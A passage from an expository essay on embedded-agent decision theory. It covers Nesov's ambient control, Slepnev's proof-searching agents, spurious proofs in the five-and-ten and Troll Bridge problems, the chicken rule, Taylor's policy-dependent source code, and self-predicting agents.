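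Yet `world3` contains no false statement. Like the faulty rewriting of Newcomb's problem that missed the predictor's call, it gives the right payoff for the action the agent actually takes, so running `world2()` can't expose the missing dependence. The reason to prefer W, which replaces both calls with the agent's choice, is that `agent()` and `agent2()` return the same number. With `world3`, the agent has to notice this for itself.

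### Nesov's argument

Nesov calls the temptation to rely on the exposed argument "explicit dependence bias". His case for avoiding it has four premises:

- The world is a constant program, so its code alone determines its output, and it has no control variables.
- An agent's decision determines the output of every program that is logically tied to it, wherever that program runs and whatever it looks like.
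- A function supplied with the problem may expose some of these ties and hide others, and an agent that trusts the function will overlook the hidden ones.
- The definitions of the agent and the world already contain the information needed to find the ties.

He concludes that the agent should reconstruct the dependence from those two definitions. If a problem comes with an explicit function such as `world3`, the agent should first insert its own program into it, forget where it was inserted, and then look for every dependence from scratch. Doing this to `world3` gives back `world2()`.

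A causal decision theorist will reject the second premise. They can agree that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()` but deny that the agent's choice determines what `agent2()` returns. The third premise is hard to dispute after `world3`, but it counts only against a function that omits a dependence. An agent that maximises a correct W takes one box, and Nesov's argument gives no reason why it shouldn't. To rule out W too, Nesov must also claim that nobody can supply the correct function. That claim is plausible for the physical universe but much less so for an invented problem.

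The fourth premise is true in principle but weaker than it seems. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same output, so an agent can't be sure of finding every link in every possible world. A person writing W by hand has the same limitation, unless they built the world and know where they put the links.

Nesov points out in the comments that the agent needn't appear in the world program under its own name. One could replace the remaining call in `world2()` with a call to a third equivalent program, `agent3()`. Replacing every call to the agent with a parameter, as instructed, would then produce no parameter, but the agent would still control the outcome. He named this ambient control, because the agent may exert it from anywhere in the world and has to work out where.

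His agents receive no observations, but the setup can handle observations if the agent outputs a program that takes them as input. The agent then makes one unconditional choice of a conditional plan, or policy.

### Links that are partial or accidental

An exact equivalent like `agent2()` is the easiest kind of hidden link to put into W. Dai's original proposal also allowed looser links, such as a program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output.

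Suppose the agent outputs two bits. The first is 0 for one box and 1 for both, and the second specifies which hand it uses. If the predictor runs a program that returns the first bit, the correct replacement is

```
forecast = pi["boxes"][0]
```

which discards the second bit. Whoever writes W needs to know what the predictor's program has in common with the agent as well as that they are connected.

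Dai's other example was a program that agrees with the agent on some inputs but not on others. Suppose it agrees on even-numbered inputs. If the predictor consults it about input 4, W should look up π(4). For input 5, the right replacement depends on how the two programs differ on odd-numbered inputs. If it always returns the opposite of the agent's answer there, it is linked to the agent as closely as if it always agreed, and W should look up π(5) and reverse it. If it always returns 1 there, it has no link to the agent on those inputs, and W should leave its output unchanged.

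Two programs can also return the same output without any link that the agent could use. Suppose `agent2()` consists of the single line `return 1`, and `agent()` also happens to return 1. The opaque box would be full whatever the agent did, so the agent should take both boxes. If it did, the outputs would no longer match. Writing W correctly therefore requires knowing which matches would survive a change in the agent's choice, and this is the logical counterfactual that W was supposed to avoid.

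### Finding the links by proof

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes an agent that finds such links without help. It has the source code of both `agent()` and `world()`. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form

agent() = A implies world() = U,

and then returns the action A that goes with the largest U it has found.

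For `world()`, two such theorems have short proofs. If `agent()` returns 1, both calls to it return 1 and the payoff is $1,000,000. If it returns 2, the payoff is $1,000. The agent can prove both without examining its own code. For `world2()`, it must also prove that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`. It can then derive the same two theorems, so it takes one box. If `agent2()` is the program that always returns 1, the agent instead proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and it takes both. In each case, the agent has correctly worked out from a constant program how the payoff depends on its choice.

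If the agent takes one box, "agent() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic a false premise implies anything, so the statement "agent() = 2 implies world2() = 1,000,000,000" is true. The agent would take both boxes if it could prove this statement, so the method relies on there being no such proof.

Slepnev explains why the agent won't prove two different payoffs for the same action. Suppose it could prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,000 and also that it leads to $2,000. Together, these theorems imply that the agent doesn't take both boxes, so it could prove that taking both leads to any amount, including a billion dollars. It would then take both boxes to get the billion, contradicting the theorem that it doesn't, so its axioms would be inconsistent. As long as the axioms are consistent and the search is long enough to include these extra steps, each action appears to have a single definite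 consequence.

The agent can't use this explanation to predict itself. To conclude that it has found all the relevant theorems, it would have to know that its axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove this from those axioms. So it never notices before it acts that all but one of its options are impossible.

Nesov further concludes that if the agent can recover its apparent alternatives from the actual world program, nobody has to describe them or assign them utilities. The problem statement only has to specify how to compute the utility of the world as it is.

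### The choice between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant show how a proof-searching agent can fail at the simplest possible choice. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe program returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form

"if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y",

with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

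If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, though one would expect it to fail to prove that the $5 is better and to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof in which x is greater than y, so it will take the $5.
2. If it takes the $5, it gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and anything follows from a false premise.
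3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.
5. P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is called a spurious proof. The agent believes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, and this belief is true because the agent acts on it. Further thought won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid.

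Slepnev's agent avoids this trap by picking the action with the largest payoff it has found. "Taking 10 gives 10" has a very short proof, so the agent finds it and takes the $10. This protection weakens when the world is harder to analyse. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches the shortest proofs first and acts on the first ones it finds. It takes the $10 in the simple universe. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about as short, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

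The problem doesn't depend on formal proof either. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes replacing the proof search with a module that estimates probabilities, much like Dai's mathematical intuition. The world returns 1,000 if the agent chooses 1 and 5 if it chooses 2. The module assigns 99% probability to each of the statements "choosing 1 gives 1" and "choosing 2 gives 5", so the agent chooses 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent doesn't choose 1. Someone who graded the module on how much probability it gave to false statements would find nothing wrong with it, although the agent got 995 less than it could have. A good mathematical intuition must therefore do more than avoid falsehoods, and Dai left open what else it must do.

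W(π) avoids this difficulty, because running it on a table whose entry is "10" requires no theorem about what the agent's own program returns.

### Taking any action that is proved impossible

Nesov mentions one repair in a 2012 reply to a commenter. If the agent ever proves that it won't perform some action, it performs that action at once. He calls this the diagonal or "chicken" rule, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

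An agent with consistent axioms never has to apply this rule, self-destructive as it sounds. If the agent found a proof from its axioms that it won't take the $10, it would take the $10. Because that decision is the result of a finite computation, the axioms would also prove that the agent takes the $10, which would make them inconsistent. So consistent axioms never prove any action impossible, at least by a proof short enough for the agent to find.

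This deals with the spurious proof above. The axioms prove the honest statement that taking 10 gives 10. If they also proved that taking 10 gives 0, the two together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule has made this unprovable. So where the axioms prove an honest consequence for an action, they can't also prove a false one. (The agent's check has to be long enough to cover the combined proof.)

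The rule doesn't supply missing proofs of an action's real consequences. If the world is too complicated for the agent to prove what taking the $10 would lead to, the agent has no genuine proof to contradict a spurious one. The agent's response to an inconsistency in its axioms is also now part of its program, so another part of the world can respond to this behaviour.

The Troll Bridge problem exploits this. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if and only if the agent crosses while the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent follows the chicken rule first. If the rule doesn't apply, the agent stays put if it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and crosses if it can't. Suppose it can prove this. It will then cross only if the chicken rule makes it, which happens only if it has proved that it won't cross. In that case its axioms would be inconsistent,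 so the troll would blow up the bridge. This shows that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. The agent stays where it is, although its axioms are consistent and the bridge is safe.

An agent can't be sure that its hardware will do what its code specifies, and people often suggest that this uncertainty would help. Demski and Garrabrant agree that it can make the alternatives possible, but not that it makes the agent's expectations about them reasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and an agent with damaged circuits would probably do many other foolish things. It concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made a mistake, because it has evaluated the damage rather than the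 path.

Another suggestion is to have the agent occasionally take an action at random, without being able to predict when, and learn from the results. This works in many repeated problems, but the agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a superb judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A theft that results from a rare random choice may go unpredicted and unpunished, so stealing looks profitable, even though an applicant with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

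### What proof search adds

For some world programs, the agent can avoid the difficulties of proof search by replacing every call to itself with a constant, running the program once for each action, and picking the action with the best result. Drahflow, a commenter, suggested this under Nesov's post in 2010, and Nesov answered "See world2()". The procedure works for `world()`, where both links are visible. In `world2()`, it replaces one call but leaves `agent2()` unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes.

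A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* raised the same point, asking Slepnev what his algorithm added to the simpler one when the world depends on the agent only through easily identified calls. "Admittedly, not much", Slepnev replied, except that his agent would notice if the world called a program that provably returns the same value as the agent. He said he had written the post to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives, and he agreed that the algorithm was completely impractical.

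The same commenter raised a worry that favours W. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, each route has a definite length regardless of how anyone looks for it, so we can compare a quick approximate method with the best route. In Slepnev's approach, the result of choosing differently depends on the agent's own search for proofs, so it isn't obvious what an approximate method should approximate. Slepnev answered that we can tell the agent apart from the world even though the agent can't, so we can try different agents in the same world and compare what the world returns. This is a good answer for people designing agents, but it relies on a division between agent and world that the agent itself doesn't have.

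### The solver's strategy as the world's input

The critic who raised the prime-number example wanted to make this division part of the formalism, with the solver's strategy as the world program's input. The world program must then be self-contained, referring to the agent's choices only through this input. The critic saw this mostly as a reorganisation, since results would carry over between the two schemes, but thought it would make incomplete problem descriptions easier to spot.

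It is hard to check whether a world program is self-contained in this sense. The critic suggested running it through a compiler, which reports any name the program uses but doesn't define. But `world3` passes that test if the code of `agent2()` is included, even though it still has a hidden link to the agent. An opponent in the discussion offered a more extreme case, in which a world program contains a planet, a few billion people, and a copy of the agent's code with everything renamed and buried under several layers of emulated computers. Inspecting the names would not reveal that this world depends on the agent.

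The critic objected that this breaks the rules. The strategy doesn't exist yet when someone writes the world program, so anyone who puts a copy of the agent in the world must also include the rule for copying it. The opponent replied that one can copy the agent's code without knowing what strategy it will produce, and that we don't get to choose the real world, which may depend on us in very convoluted ways.

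As the critic's demand shows, `world2()` leaves out how `agent2()` came to be equivalent to the agent. If the predictor produced `agent2()` by translating the agent's code into another language, a different agent would have led to a different `agent2()`. If a stranger wrote `agent2()` years ago and it is equivalent to the agent by luck, a different agent would have faced the same `agent2()`. The text of `world2()` is identical in both cases, but a programmer deciding what agent to write should write a one-boxer in the first and a two-boxer in the second, where the forecast is already fixed and a two-boxer would get $1,000 more. Nesov's agent takes one box in both cases because it reasons from the equivalence, regardless of how it came about.

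Nesov replied to the critic that the scheme assumes the problem has already been solved. If the world program is guaranteed to take the strategy as input in all the right places, there is nothing left to infer and no need for UDT. An agent without that guarantee still has to find the correct version, and believing that one exists doesn't help.

The critic's scheme is good for stating problems and comparing solutions, because the person who writes the problem knows where the links are. Nesov was describing an agent in a world where nobody has marked the links for it. The critic is right that an agent can't be blamed for missing a link that the problem doesn't determine. But in `world2()` the agent can find the link itself, and it gets $1,000 if it waits for someone to point the link out.

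### An environment that is not a function

Demski and Garrabrant restate Nesov's point in the vocabulary of programming, where every value has a type. A number has one type, and a function from actions to numbers has another. Arg max, the standard recipe for choosing, takes such a function and returns the action with the highest value. But an embedded agent, they write, must optimise an environment that is "not of type 'function'". In Nesov's programs, for example, arg max can directly take `world3`, which is a function, but not `world2()`, which is just a number.

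Demski and Garrabrant also explain why such problems look easy on paper. When we invent a decision problem, we stand outside it and can replace an agent that does badly with another. To do this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and they regard making this division as most of the work. The five-and-ten problem requires cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world. Newcomb-like problems contain several pieces of roughly that shape, and it is unclear how many to cut out. One idea is that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over programs that resemble it less, but they ask how this would work. The dependence functions of Cooper and colleagues give an exact answer for any given problem, but someone has to supply them.

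Their claim is about what the agent starts with, not whether a suitable function exists. One does exist for any world that depends on the agent only through its policy. They consider the possibility that there is no correct function to find and that agents simply invent their alternatives, but they don't think this removes the mystery. People reliably take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will, and nobody has yet written down a formal reasoner that does whatever people are doing.

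### Judging agents from outside

Chris Leong accepts that the inside and outside views differ and suggests choosing between them explicitly. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* considers an agent that knows it maximises expected utility. The agent uses its decision theory to evaluate its options, but the theory is also a fact about the world from which the agent can infer what it will probably do and how its clones will behave. Leong calls this the embedded view. On the external view, somebody outside the problem uses a decision theory to compare agents inside it, none of which need to follow that theory.

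In Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent always takes one box, so on the embedded view it makes little sense to ask what it would have earned by taking two. The question makes sense on the external view, because the evaluator compares an agent that takes one box with a different agent that takes both, and both agents are possible.

Leong applies the same distinction to the smoking lesion, a problem much like the one with the parasite and the kittens. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and people with the lesion smoke more often. Critics have said the problem is inconsistent if everyone in it follows evidential decision theory, because everyone would then make the same choice unless the options were exactly equal in value. An evidential theorist outside the problem can still evaluate a population of agents who choose in other ways.

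Maximising W is an external evaluation in this sense, with policies in place of agents. Supposing that an updateless agent takes two boxes is no longer contradictory in the external view, because the supposition is no longer about that agent. But the evaluator still needs to know how each agent would fare. In `world2()`, someone has to decide whether `agent2()` changes when the agent does, and Leong's distinction works with any method of constructing these alternatives. An agent inside the problem may also be unable to carry out the external evaluation.

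### A different program for each policy

Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem about memoryless environments, has proposed a way for the agent to take the outside view of itself. To consider a policy, the agent imagines a world in which its source code is some program that implements that policy. For example, an agent whose program A returns 5 can consider returning 10 by imagining that its program is B, which returns 10, instead of imagining that A returns 10. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code.

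Supposing that the agent had a different program involves no contradiction. Its programmers must then have written a different program, so something earlier must have been different, perhaps a chance event or the initial state of the universe, and these are ordinary possibilities. A spurious proof also does no harm. The agent may prove that program A takes the $5, but in the world where it takes the $10 its program isn't A, so the proof doesn't apply there. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary.

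Schwarz made a similar suggestion for functional decision theory. He could not see why an agent should remain certain that it follows the theory while supposing that it does something the theory forbids.

It is hard to say which other program the agent would have had, and what else would have been different. A critic of Taylor's proposal imagines an agent that has faced the five-and-ten choice many times, with the left path always paying $10 and the right path $5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine having a program that goes right despite all this experience. Programs like that might be most common in universes where the repeated choice hardly ever comes up and the right path usually pays $100. The agent would then go right because of the payoff in universes quite unlike its own.

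The critic then makes the example more specific by supposing a series of odd programs, where the Nth goes right whenever it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. The worlds containing these programs are strange and varied, and perhaps one in ten is far better than the real one. By about N = 10, the agent can expect to find an odd program in a wonderful world. Once the agent has gone left on more than 90% of its turns, that program goes right, so going right looks attractive. The agent goes right until its share of turns spent going left falls below 90%, then goes left for a while, and so on. It never learns to go left reliably, although left has given twice the reward every time. The critic admits that this reasoning is loose.

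Taylor answers that the alternative is no less strange. If an agent is obviously better off going left, it is very hard to imagine a program that perfectly maximises its payoff going right, and much easier to imagine the agent having a different program. She accepts that her proposal shares a lot with evidential decision theory, because what the agent does becomes evidence about what kind of agent it is. The proposal therefore has the same problem with traits that correlate with a choice. For example, if short programs tend to take one box and the predictor rewards short programs, an agent that imagines a new program for each policy may imagine a shorter one for one-boxing.

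Taylor doesn't regard the proposal as a finished theory. She thinks its advantage is that nothing prevents someone from finishing it, whereas a theory of logical counterfactuals has to make sense of contradictions. But she allows the agent's model of the world to map each policy to a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and that map is a policy-parametrised world. The agent would have to learn the map, subject to constraints from physics and other theories, and she treats this as a problem that every approach shares.

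### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might also learn the links from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary Bayesian agent treats its policy as separate from its hypotheses about the environment, but these agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how both the agent and its environment behave. They revise the probabilities of these universes as they observe events, including their own actions.

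An agent of this kind can represent a hidden link without anyone writing it down. Suppose it is about to play a prisoner's dilemma with another program, and that its hypotheses give these probabilities to the four possible results:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the other program cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the agent defects, this probability falls to 0.2. The other program therefore matches the agent's move with probability 0.8, like the imperfect twin. With the same payoffs as in the twin game, this is above the threshold of 5/7, so the agent cooperates. The two programs don't have to be equivalent, so the agent doesn't need to prove that they are.

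Meulemans and colleagues argue that we should expect such correlations. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as when several AI systems come from the same base model, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to a similar task. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse code. An agent whose prior favors simpler universes will therefore expect other agents to resemble it to some degree, even before seeing any evidence.

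This partly achieves Nesov's aim, because the agent itself infers the dependence. But the approach still relies on several assumptions, including that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition known as having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy when the universe contains other agents of the same kind, because each agent's hypotheses must cover the others, whose hypotheses must cover it in turn. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it using reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and they answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. No ordinary computer could run these ideal agents exactly.

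The agents also choose by evidential reasoning, treating their own actions as evidence about the rest of the universe. In `world2()`, this gives the right answer if the agent's hypotheses link `agent()` to `agent2()`. But correlation can also come from a common cause, as with the kittens, and the agent has to rely on its other knowledge to tell the difference. An agent that becomes certain of its own action also can't condition on any other action, because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero.

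Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge to the truth and their behaviour approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, because nothing it observes would correct them. An agent that always took the $5 could predict every observation correctly and still believe that the $10 was worthless.
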